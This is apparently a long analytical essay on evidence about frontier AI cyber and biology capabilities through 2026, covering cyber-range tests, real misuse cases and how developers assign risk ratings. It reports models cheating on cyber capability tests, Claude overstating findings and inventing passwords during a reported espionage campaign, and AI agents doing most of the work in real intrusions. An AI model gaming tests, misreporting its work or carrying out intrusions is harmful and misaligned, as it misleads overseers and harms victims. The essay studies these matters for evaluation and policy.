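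Those counts are too high to be explained by luck. A model that succeeded half the time would succeed 12 times in a row about once in 4,000 tries, and one that succeeded 78% of the time would do so only about once in 20. This measure of success was also stricter than the one OpenAI used in November 2025, when one success in 16 runs was apparently enough.

Three conditions made the task easier than a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave the models extra access from the start.

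Switching off safeguards does not affect the models' ability to do the task, but it means that a member of the public using the released model should not expect the same result. The lack of defenders is more serious, because a model whose activity is easy to detect could do well on this range and be caught quickly on a real network.

The setup error is the hardest condition to assess. It weakens the claim that the models beat a hardened network from an ordinary starting point. But if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, the error can't have been enough on its own for a model to succeed, since Sol failed every time. Real attackers also often start with more access than they should have, for example through a stolen password. Repeating the test without the error would show whether the models needed the extra access, and it would be cheap, since GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and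 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing.

The institute has tested only OpenAI models on Zero Energy so far, though it expects to test other companies' models. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the NCSC, without waiting for those results, told organizations to reassess their resilience now.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives some reason for caution about the word "hardened". It concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. This is compatible with the Zero Energy result if Irregular's targets were better protected than Zero Energy or if the extra access made a large difference. Either way, the Zero Energy result does not show that the model can break into any well-run network.

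Cheating is another reason to look beyond the counts. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a July 2026 report that the institute had found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. It is fairly clear when a model has found the answer to a puzzle without solving the problem. Cheating is harder to identify on a network with no intended route, because an unexpected way in may be what the test is meant to find. Testers therefore have to read the record of each run to decide whether the model attacked the network or a flaw in the simulation.

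### How far the 2025 results foretold this

By November 2025, a model had completed six short intrusions on networks without defenders. In April 2026, Mythos Preview completed a longer one on a similar kind of network. A reader of the November table alone could reasonably have expected this within a year.

The zero scores in July and August were much less useful as a warning. They could have meant that models were years away from a full intrusion or that they were one improvement in persistence away, and the second turned out to be closer to the truth. Milestones and results with hints were better early signs than the main score. The most useful of these in August came from gpt-5-thinking-mini, a model few people would have thought to watch.

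The institute's own trend estimates were too slow as well. It measures progress by *time horizon*, the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, that models can complete at a given level of reliability. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated a doubling time of eight months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Over a year, the two estimates imply very different growth:

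2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 times

2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9 times

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. The forecast was right about the direction, but the November figure implied less than half as much growth as the February one. The estimates come from narrow cyber tasks, so they don't directly predict results on a cyber range.

They also depend on how much computing the testers allow. The February figure was based on a fixed limit on the amount of text a model could process. The AI Security Institute has since found that raising such limits changes the capability it measures and how fast the leading models seem to improve. Some of the apparent acceleration may therefore come from better measurement of what models could already do, as probably happened on OpenAI's range between August and November.

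The completion of Zero Energy was much harder to foresee. The 2025 scenarios on OpenAI's range had planted routes and weak security, so extending their trend to a reviewed network with no planted route meant guessing how much harder that network would be. Even the institute that designed Zero Energy, which was best placed to guess, was wrong. Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reports that the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved "for a lot longer", although it designed the range after seeing Mythos Preview complete The Last Ones.

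Progress against active defenders is even harder to predict from these results, but Irregular's scores suggest it may be slower. On Irregular's network challenges, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% and GPT-6 Astra 100%, up from the 49% and 37% that OpenAI reported for its two models in 2025. On challenges about avoiding detection, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 51% and GPT-6 Astra 52%, about the same as GPT-5's 51% in August 2025. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max averaged 43% on those challenges in November 2025.

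Irregular may have made its detection challenges harder over that period, in which case models would have improved despite the flat scores. But if the challenges stayed roughly the same, models have become far better at getting through networks and hardly any better at avoiding detection. Ranges without defenders would then measure the part of an attack on which models have improved most.

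## Evidence from real use

A test shows what a model can do under conditions the tester chose. A case of real misuse shows that a person with a motive got a model to work against a target whose owner had not agreed to take part. It rarely shows how much the model helped, because there is no control group and nobody knows what the same person would have managed without it.

By the end of 2025, evidence from real use was much stronger for cyber than for biology. An extortionist and a state-linked group had both used a commercial model to break into real organizations. In biology, the only case was an alleged plot whose main suspect had consulted a chatbot, and there was no sign that the chatbot had helped much. Biological attacks are so rare that even a large increase could go unnoticed for years, which makes this contrast less informative.

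### Extortion and espionage with Claude

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and then threatened to publish it. The operation may have affected at least 17 organizations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000, and a few were higher. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone paid.

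Claude itself acted inside the victims' networks, helped decide which data to take, and analyzed the victims' finances to work out how much to demand. Anthropic concluded that one operator had achieved the impact of a whole criminal team, though it later stressed that a human was still directing the work.

In the same report, Anthropic said that people with few technical skills had used AI to develop ransomware, which would once have taken years of training. This is compatible with the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, even though AI gave novices little measurable benefit there, because a trial's results include everyone who tried and failed, while a misuse report covers only the people who got far enough to be noticed.

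In November, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described the larger case, an operation that the company detected in mid-September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means five, the group breached about one target in six, though there may have been other intrusions that Anthropic could not confirm.

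Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one of its examples, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours, and the human operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next stage. In another, Claude worked for 2 to 6 hours and the human for 5 to 20 minutes. In both examples, the human's share of the combined time was at most about 14%.

However, the time the humans spent is a poor measure of how important they were. They chose the targets and decided when to proceed. They also had to check Claude's work, because Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made things up. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, and presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

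These errors are relevant to OpenAI's argument that occasional mistakes are incompatible with large-scale operations. The campaign's model made many mistakes but was evidently still useful to a competent attacker. The group got into several organizations because skilled people were there to catch the mistakes and because it did not need to breach most of its targets.

The campaign also suggests that tests of models working alone understated the danger from models working with experts. In August 2025, GPT-5 failed every scenario on OpenAI's simulated network when it had no help. A month later, attackers were using Anthropic's model, Claude, to help them break into real networks. The comparison is loose because the real targets may have been easier in some respects and the attackers had built software to coordinate Claude's work, though any serious attacker would probably do the same.

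### The dispute over the espionage report

BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reports that some security researchers and AI practitioners called Anthropic's account "made up" or thought the company had overstated the incident.

In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the British security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organizations check whether the same attackers have been in their systems. He added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them.

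Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others with whom it had information-sharing agreements. That addresses the concern about defenders, but it does not help outsiders verify the company's account.

Beaumont is right that the techniques were familiar, and Anthropic had said much the same. Anthropic's claim was about labor, and Klein told CyberScoop that the work would otherwise have taken about ten people. If so, the lack of new techniques hardly matters, because a group that needs one operator instead of ten can attack more organizations with the same staff.

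The estimate of ten people is the weak part because it is a judgment about an attack that never happened, much like a biology red-teamer's guess about what a novice could have done alone. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), made the strongest version of this objection. She credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign, but said it was still unclear which tasks AI had accelerated and which ordinary tools could have handled. She also wanted to know how often humans had stepped in and how reliable Claude's output had been.

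Klein conceded part of this. People had built the framework that coordinated Claude, he said, and that was the hardest part of the whole system. The 80% to 90% figure therefore describes the running of the attacks and apparently leaves out most of the preparation. (The article's opening also describes the group as breaching at least 30 organizations, when Anthropic counted about 30 targets and a handful of confirmed intrusions.)

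It was odd for a state-sponsored group to use an American company's model, because the company could monitor what it did. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, suggested that the attackers wanted people to notice. That is speculation, but if she is right, the campaign may not be typical of how states use AI, and quieter operations would have gone unreported.

Later cases make the November report look less like a one-off. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that the way of working the company described in November has since spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. One group, whose activity matched public reporting on a Russian espionage operation, targeted more than 20 organizations. In another case, criminals broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with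 AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

Some outside evidence supports these accounts. Microsoft had published its own report in July on a method that the Russian group used. But Anthropic is the only source for most of what Claude contributed. It chose the cases because they were notable, so they can't show how common such attacks are.

### Flaws in released software

AI systems also found flaws in working software in 2025. In this case, outsiders could check the results, because the software's owner can reproduce a reported flaw whether a person or an AI found it.

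The best-documented example involves React, a library for building website interfaces. Infosecurity Magazine's *React.js Hit by Maximum-Severity 'React2Shell' Vulnerability* reports that the researcher Lachlan Davidson disclosed a critical flaw in it on November 29. There is no reason to credit AI with that discovery. But React (2025) announced on December 11 that researchers probing the repair had found two more flaws, one that could expose a site's source code and another that could knock a site offline. Neither let an attacker run code on the server, as the first flaw did, but they were serious enough that users who had already updated had to update again.

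OpenAI reported that a researcher using GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had found the source-code flaw. Privy, whose team did the work, describes it as an ordinary security investigation with a new tool. The team reproduced the known problem, wrote small test programs and tried malformed inputs, as it would have done without the model. Privy also points out that researchers often find related flaws after a critical one is disclosed.

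This is good evidence that the model's ability extended beyond puzzles, since nobody had planted the flaw or promised that one existed. It is weaker evidence of autonomy, because experienced people picked a promising place to look and supervised the search. We also don't know how many other researchers used the same model on other software that month and found nothing.

Bug bounty programs, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws, provided evidence of scale. According to CyberScoop, a tool from the startup XBOW topped the leaderboards of bug bounty companies such as HackerOne in 2025. An automated tool can examine far more software than a person can, so its rank may reflect volume more than skill. Volume might still be enough for an attacker looking for any weak target.

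### More flaws, but slower growth in exploitation

The number of recorded flaws rose sharply in 2026. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries in the public catalog by November 13. Another count was 97,664 the next morning, about twice the 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributed most of what the company was seeing to AI-assisted searching.

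Anthropic's program for finding flaws accounted for only 442 of the year's entries, or about 0.5%, so most of the growth must have come from elsewhere. Epoch AI (2026) notes a large jump in reports around April 7, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, but warns that reporting practices vary a lot. For example, the maintainers of Linux in 2024 began issuing catalog numbers for thousands of bug fixes, which raised the total without increasing the risk to users.

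Attackers used only a small fraction of the flaws newly found in 2026. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) compares the number of flaws VulnCheck newly listed as exploited with the number newly recorded. The ratio was 1.4% in the first half of 2026, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023, and KIberblick reports that it was still about 1.4% in November.

Exploitation still grew, because the share of recorded flaws that were exploited held steady while the total rose quickly. At 1.4%, 100,000 recorded flaws imply about 1,400 newly exploited ones by mid-November, compared with the 884 that VulnCheck (2026) added to its list in all of 2025. On this rough estimate, exploited flaws rose by more than half while recorded flaws doubled.

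Two other counts also show exploitation rising more slowly than discovery. Cisco's threat intelligence unit used CISA's list of exploited flaws for its count (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Google did a separate count, reported by the news site The Record (Greig, 2026, *Google*).

| Source of the count | Period | Recorded flaws | Exploited flaws |
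|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | First half of 2026, against the previous six months | Up 45% | Up 10% |
| Cisco Talos | Year to October 2026 report | Up 105% | Up 37% |
| Google | January to August 2026 | From 5,045 to 10,740 a month | 141, against 127 in all of 2025 |

Google counted 141 exploited flaws in eight months, or about 212 a year, a rise of two-thirds. That is well above VulnCheck's 10% rise, but the two companies count different things, and Google's monthly total of recorded flaws also doubled.

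Garrity found that the median time between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in early 2026. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to study published patches and work out how to attack systems that have not yet installed them. However, about 200 flaws came under attack within a month of publication in the first half of 2026, almost the same as in earlier years.

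Garrity also looked at 1,061 flaws that researchers had credited AI with finding. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, which is about the rate for all flaws. He concluded that people had overhyped AI-assisted discovery and that its effect so far had been "real but modest".

That may be right about discoveries by defenders, but the sample is weak evidence about attackers. All 1,061 flaws are in the public catalog, mostly because someone reported them so that the software's owner could fix them. A criminal who finds a flaw with AI has no reason to report it or mention the AI. As Garrity points out, exploitation often comes to light months or years after a flaw is published, so the ratio for 2026 will probably rise.

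Counting exploited flaws also misses other kinds of harm. One flaw may affect a single website or thousands of companies, and many intrusions begin with a stolen password and need no new flaw. Anthropic thinks AI helps attackers most by letting them work faster and against more targets at every stage of an attack. If so, the harm could grow a great deal while the number of exploited flaws hardly changes.

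### Documented cases in biology

The clearest public case of AI use in an alleged biological plot comes from India. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) reports that police in Gujarat arrested a 35-year-old doctor whom they accused of trying to extract a lethal toxin for an attack on behalf of the Islamic State group. A lead investigator said the doctor had sought advice from ChatGPT and Google's AI-powered search. OpenAI replied that, judging by public reports, the information was already available online.

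In *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface*, Alexe (2026) adds that the doctor had two younger accomplices and had not managed to isolate the toxin when police stopped the plot. She dates the plot's discovery to November 2025, while the newspaper puts the arrest in August.

The case shows that a doctor whom police suspect of planning mass murder thought a chatbot was worth consulting, but it doesn't show uplift. The doctor also used ordinary search engines, and the attempt seems to have stalled at the same point as earlier ones. Alexe cites a count of more than 40 plots and incidents involving the same toxin since the late 1970s, none of which caused mass casualties, generally because the attackers' preparations were crude. A trained doctor is also closer to the semi-skilled user who worried OpenAI's red-teamers than to the novice described in the 2025 thresholds.

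The New York Times also obtained more than a dozen conversations in which chatbots gave scientists alarming answers about biological weapons. The scientists were testing the models and meant no harm, so the conversations belong with the red-teaming evidence.

Developers have disclosed very little about suspicious biological use of their own models. When Anthropic described five cases in September 2026, it said that, to its knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before. The cases involved working scientists in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer its models, several of them on state-supported projects. Their research could have served medicine or weapons, and Anthropic said it was not claiming that they intended harm.

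Claude's contribution varied a lot. In one case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on a virus with pandemic potential. Anthropic's safeguards had confined the researcher to its weakest models, which the company judged gave mostly clerical help. In another case, the newer Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for virus research in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The safeguards did not block the work because its stated aim was to weaken the virus.

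Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It described its five cases as evidence of persistent, covert use by researchers linked to such states, "not of the imminence of biological threats". The cases therefore do little to confirm the warnings of 2025, which were mainly about novices and known weapons.

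### Why the absence of biological cases is weak evidence

If AI had made biological weapons easy for almost anyone to make, some sign of it would probably have appeared by now, given how many people use these models. The public record is evidence against that extreme view, but it is much less useful for judging whether AI has doubled or tripled a small risk.

The New York Times puts the number of biological attacks since 1970 at a few dozen, nearly all fairly small. Forty attacks in 56 years would be about 0.7 a year. If attacks happen independently of one another, the chance of a year with none is

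e^(−0.7) ≈ 50% if AI has had no effect

e^(−1.4) ≈ 25% if AI has doubled the rate

A year without an attack is only twice as likely in the first scenario as in the second, so it is weak evidence for the first. Attacks that kill thousands, which are the kind the companies' thresholds concern, are normally so rare that even several years without one would be almost no evidence either way.

In cyber, by contrast, VulnCheck recorded 495 newly exploited flaws in six months, up from about 450 in the six months before. If AI had doubled the number, anyone watching the figures would have noticed.

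Attacks on computers also leave records, even when the victim doesn't notice them. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes how VulnCheck set up decoy copies of a medical records system with newly published flaws. The first attacks arrived within about a day, and the decoys logged more than 1,000 in 23 days. There is no biological equivalent of a decoy that attracts attempts at this rate. None of the medical records system's flaws was on CISA's list, so even the official cyber record is incomplete.

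A biological plot may take months or years, and its early stages can look like study. Alexe notes that investigators have traditionally watched for suspicious purchases, laboratory activity and the movements of trained people. Someone who does the early planning with a chatbot may show none of these signs until much later, and if they run a downloaded model on a private computer, the developer has no record of it either. Even when developers have records, they often can't tell a weapons researcher from a vaccine researcher, because both may ask the same questions.

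Anthropic and OpenAI both tightened their biological safeguards in mid-2025, so a lack of cases of biological misuse since then could mean that the models were never very dangerous, that the safeguards worked, or that few people tried. The evidence on cyber misuse is also incomplete, because investigators can seldom tell from an attack's logs whether the attacker used AI. But they at least have attacks to examine for a model's role, whereas there are hardly any biological attacks to study.

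## How test results became capability ratings

At OpenAI, an internal body called the Safety Advisory Group reviews a new model's test results and recommends a rating to the company's leaders. The results are seldom conclusive, so the rating depends on how the company treats the remaining uncertainty. In 2025, OpenAI responded to uncertainty by choosing the higher rating in biology but the lower one in cyber. A model's rating of High in biology and below High in cyber therefore did not mean that the biological evidence was stronger.

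### Why OpenAI and Anthropic raised their biology ratings

ChatGPT agent received a High rating although OpenAI found that it scored no higher than earlier models on SecureBio's virology troubleshooting questions. GPT-4o, a much older model, had already beaten the average human score on those questions. The agent scored higher than the other models on the written version of ProtocolQA, but lower than the median scientist.

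OpenAI argued instead that several gains, each of which looked minor by itself, could together carry a model over the High threshold, since its earlier models were already "on the cusp". This worry is sensible, because five successive improvements of 10% compound to about 61% (1.1^5 ≈ 1.61), and a developer that only compared each new model with the last one might never see a reason to act. But the argument doesn't show which model crosses the threshold. It would have applied about as well to the model before ChatGPT agent or the one after.

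In the same assessment, OpenAI found the agent's hacking ability comparable to o3's and rated it below High. SecureBio had found the agent about as good as o3 on biology tasks that didn't require combining many sources. So the agent, which was only modestly better than o3 in biology and no better in cyber, got a new rating only in biology.

Three weeks later, OpenAI gave a different reason. It said that GPT-5's reasoning model was still on the cusp, and that the company was applying the High safeguards "primarily to ensure organizational readiness for future updates". That reason would hold even if GPT-5 were harmless. SecureBio's results gave no sign of a jump in capability either. The model scored 41.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test and o3 scored 42.0%, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

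OpenAI had released o3 in April without a High rating. Between April and August, the rating changed while scores on this test stayed flat. This may be partly because OpenAI had already built the safeguards and switched them on for ChatGPT agent, and leaving them on for GPT-5 was easier than removing them and restoring them a few months later.

In November, OpenAI said it was treating GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as High in biology, as it had done for GPT-5, and offered no new argument.

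Anthropic's decision in May followed more directly from its tests. Its policy required it to show that Claude Opus 4 was far enough below the threshold, and it couldn't, partly because the uplift in its planning trial (2.53 times the control score) was so close to the 2.8 it considered acceptable. Anthropic put Claude Sonnet 4 through the same process and released it under the lower safeguards. The ASL-3 decision was still a precaution, but outsiders can learn more from it than from OpenAI's rating of GPT-5, because Sonnet 4's weaker results evidently led to a different decision.

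### What a model had to do to reach High in cyber

A model meets OpenAI's definition of High in cyber if it can automate either whole operations or the discovery and exploitation of important flaws. For its November assessment, the company examined past cyber incidents that had caused severe harm by either route. It concluded that all of them had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, carrying an attack through from start to finish, and working consistently enough to do damage at scale or avoid detection. It associated its capture-the-flag challenges, its simulated network and CVE-Bench with these skills, and required a model to excel on all three tests.

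This turned an "or" into an "and", so a model that was excellent at finding and exploiting flaws but poor at moving through a network would fail OpenAI's tests, even though it would seem to satisfy the second route as written. The historical analysis gives some support for the stricter reading, but it shows only that the attackers needed all three skills between them, and people can supply a skill that the model lacks. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported that same month, the operators had to check Claude's work because it was frequently unreliable, but they still got into several organizations.

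OpenAI added that excelling on all three tests was "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating, which seems to mean that no score could be enough on its own. That didn't decide GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's rating, because the model had missed the company's thresholds on two of the tests, the capture-the-flag challenges and CVE-Bench. After reviewing all the evidence, the Safety Advisory Group recommended against High.

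The result did not reassure the group, which asked for harder tests, faster investment in safeguards, and continued attention to elicitation when outside firms tested the models. It also suggested that OpenAI consider evaluating routes to cyber harm beyond the two in its framework. An obvious candidate would be an attack in which the model does most of the work and people do the rest.

OpenAI's December *GPT-5.2-Codex System Card* again describes the company's next coding model as very capable but below High, and again predicts that models will cross that threshold "in the near future".

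### Two burdens of proof

The difference is easiest to see with the decisions side by side.

| | Biology, July and August 2025 | Cyber, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's view of how close models were | "On the cusp" of High | Likely to cross "in the near future" |
| Where the model did well | Beat typical experts on virology questions | Solved most scenarios on the simulated network |
| Where it fell short | Below the median scientist on written laboratory questions | Below OpenAI's thresholds on capture-the-flag challenges and CVE-Bench |
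| Rating | High | Below High |

If OpenAI had applied its cyber rule to biology and required a model to reach the expert score on every test, ProtocolQA alone would have kept all the models in the July, August and November results below High. If it had applied its biology rule to cyber, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would probably have been rated High in November, because the company thought the threshold was close and the model had improved by much more than a small step.

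The swap isn't perfectly fair, because OpenAI never described ProtocolQA as a test that a dangerous model must pass, and there are good reasons not to treat it as one. The outside evaluators also reached different conclusions. SecureBio had told OpenAI that ChatGPT agent had some new abilities that would be useful to a malicious actor, while Irregular thought GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would give only limited help to a moderately skilled one. OpenAI therefore had some reason to be less concerned about cyber than its own test scores suggest. But OpenAI knew that Irregular hadn't made full use of the model's ability to work for long periods.

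Scoring rules differed as well. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains, in its biology results, that the company counts refusals as correct answers when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. This guards against underestimating a model that knows the answer and won't give it. On CVE-Bench the strictness worked the other way, because a model had to succeed reliably on single attempts and OpenAI treated even occasional mistakes as disqualifying. (Its capture-the-flag rule gave credit for one success in many attempts, so the cyber scoring was not strict throughout.)

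A High rating in biology thus meant that OpenAI couldn't exclude the danger, or wanted to prepare for a later model that might pose it. A rating below High in cyber meant that the model had failed at least one test that OpenAI considered essential. Neither rating gives a probability. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could have been closer to the cyber threshold than to the biological one and still received the same two ratings.

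Anthropic's ratings don't allow this comparison, because the company had no formal cyber threshold in 2025 for doubt to push a model across.

### Is a double standard defensible?

There is a reasonable case for requiring less evidence in biology than in cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework sets the same minimum for severe harm in both domains, but the worst biological outcomes are much worse. A pandemic could kill millions, and nobody can recall a virus once it is spreading. Organizations can usually repair software and restore data from backups after a cyberattack, though some attacks, such as those on hospitals, do harm that backups cannot undo.

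Some simple arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose that safeguards cost *C* and would prevent a loss of *L* if the model turned out to be dangerous. If *p* is the probability that it is, the safeguards are worth having when

*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C* ÷ *L*

If the loss in biology is ten times as large as in cyber and the safeguards cost half as much, the break-even probability for biology is a twentieth of the cyber figure. A company that would act on cyber at a 20% chance of danger should then act on biology at 1%. These numbers are invented, and the real ones are very hard to estimate. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes its estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) misuse as "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data. Still, it's difficult to find plausible values that make the two break-even probabilities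 equal.

The other half of the case is that safeguards also hinder legitimate users. Defenders routinely look for flaws and write test attacks, and OpenAI pointed out in November that defensive and offensive behavior often look very similar, so a filter that blocks attackers will also block some defenders. Biologists face the same problem, but probably fewer users need detailed help with dangerous pathogens than with software security.

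OpenAI's later conduct weakens this second argument. When it first applied its High cyber safeguards, in February 2026, logged-in users kept access to the model's cyber abilities by default, subject to monitoring. People who often used the riskier functions had to verify their identity. These safeguards inconvenience defenders but don't take the tool away from them, and OpenAI could presumably have applied them a few months earlier.

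OpenAI may not have been ready for a High rating in November. It described the February safeguards as the product of months of work, so a High rating in November might have delayed the release. The prospect of a delay would have given the company a commercial reason to prefer the lower rating. This doesn't show that the incentive influenced the decision, and the November model already ran with monitoring that OpenAI had introduced for an earlier coding model. But the incentive is a good reason for a company to publish its rule for assigning ratings before it sees the test results.

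Different stakes justify different safeguards, but not different descriptions of what a model can do. A company could say that it put the chance of dangerous capability at 10% in both domains, but considered that enough to act on only in biology. Readers would then know that the company treated the two domains differently because of the stakes, not the evidence.

Another criticism is that a poor score on OpenAI's cyber tests could count against a High rating, but in November no good score could have established one. The company could therefore always have responded to a good score by asking for a harder test. OpenAI was right to be somewhat cautious about the scores, because the simulated network had no defenders. But once a model has passed every test its developer could devise, the developer should at least have to show why the rating isn't High.

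OpenAI also didn't publish the passing scores that did much to decide its cyber rating. It reported GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's results on the capture-the-flag challenges and CVE-Bench and said they were not enough, but outsiders couldn't tell how far the model had fallen short or whether the company had set the thresholds in advance. For the simulated network, OpenAI didn't say whether six passes out of eight were sufficient. It's hard to see how publishing a cutoff would have helped an attacker. In biology, OpenAI published its expert scores, but they didn't decide the rating, because it rated models High while they were still below some of those scores.

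### Google's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 2.0 adds an *alert threshold* for models that are close to a critical level but haven't demonstrably reached it. The threshold is a result on early-warning tests that signals that a model may reach the critical level before Google runs the tests again.

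Google has used this label in both domains. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) came out on August 1, about two weeks after OpenAI's decision on ChatGPT agent. According to the news site The Decoder, Google said that Deep Think, a version of Gemini built for longer reasoning, may have reached the alert threshold for the first level of CBRN uplift. By Google's definition, an alert means only that the critical level may be near, so The Decoder went too far in saying this meant the model could significantly help attackers with few resources.

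ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an annotated excerpt, quotes Google as reporting that both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyber capabilities but not the critical level. Google added that it was continuing to deploy safeguards there.

An alert level removes some of the pressure to rate an uncertain case as clearly above or below a threshold. With such a level, OpenAI could plausibly have given the same label to ChatGPT agent in biology and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in cyber, and readers would have seen that both were close to a threshold. The disadvantage is that a model can stay at the alert level indefinitely. Google reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at cyber tasks than Gemini 3 Pro, but both have the same label, so the label doesn't show how much closer the newer model is to the threshold.

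### High in February 2026, Critical in September

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber on February 5, 2026, less than three months after declining to do so for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It first treated a model as Critical seven months later.

| Date | Model | Cyber rating | OpenAI's main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Below High | Missed required thresholds |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | Below High | Not consistent enough |
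| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High, as a precaution | Passed all three tests, so High could not be ruled out |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | High | Scores close to those of GPT-5.4 Thinking |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical | Found and exploited unknown flaws in hardened software |

The evidence for GPT-5.3-Codex was better than for earlier models, mainly because of its results on the simulated network, which OpenAI had expanded to 15 scenarios. It passed 12, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex and nine for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It only matched its predecessor on capture-the-flag challenges and gained three points on CVE-Bench. However, OpenAI had said that GPT-5.2-Codex fell short on consistency, where it and GPT-5.3-Codex were only about three successful runs apart.

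OpenAI still used the same definition of High and repeated that excelling on all three tests was "necessary but not sufficient", but it now spelled out the consequence of passing. It called the passing scores "canary thresholds" and reasoned that a model that met all of them might be High and should have the safeguards. OpenAI would therefore treat such a model as High without proof that it was. This is compatible with the November wording, which had described the thresholds as marking "potentially High" capability.

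In February OpenAI began to treat uncertainty about a model's cyber capability as a reason to rate it High, as it had in biology since the previous July. But in cyber it did so only after a model had passed every test, while in biology it had done so when models were still failing some.

The announcement of GPT-5.3-Codex again presented a precaution as a finding. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". But the company's own post said OpenAI lacked definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks.

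By May, OpenAI would rate a model High because it resembled an earlier one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gives a fast, everyday model a High cyber rating because its results closely matched those of GPT-5.4 Thinking. Even when tested at a higher level of reasoning effort than users would get, it was significantly weaker than GPT-5.5 Thinking, especially on long tasks. OpenAI had similarly carried over GPT-5's High rating in biology in November 2025. This approach is cautious and takes little effort, but readers learn less about danger from each new High rating.

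### The evidence for Critical

The Critical rating was different because OpenAI presented it as a finding. A model is rated Critical for cyber capability if it can develop, without human help, working attacks on previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems". It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

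OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, said only that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI had come to that conclusion the night before. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements, and compared its response with the precautions it had taken for biology in June 2025. Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that more tests had led the company to believe that the model met the threshold.

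By then OpenAI had retired the capture-the-flag challenges and CVE-Bench, which models had saturated, and replaced them with tasks closer to professional research on software flaws. Astra scored 100% on one of them, ExploitBench, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the model may have known some of the flaws from its training. In one case Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI therefore built a second set of 20 flaws that became public only after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra still far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on this set, and it found two flaws that nobody had reported.

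The most persuasive evidence came from tests on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a widely used browser and asked it to find and exploit unknown flaws. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the research. Astra succeeded after 29 hours, but against a build that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It succeeded against the official release after another 12 hours. It also produced a working attack on a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

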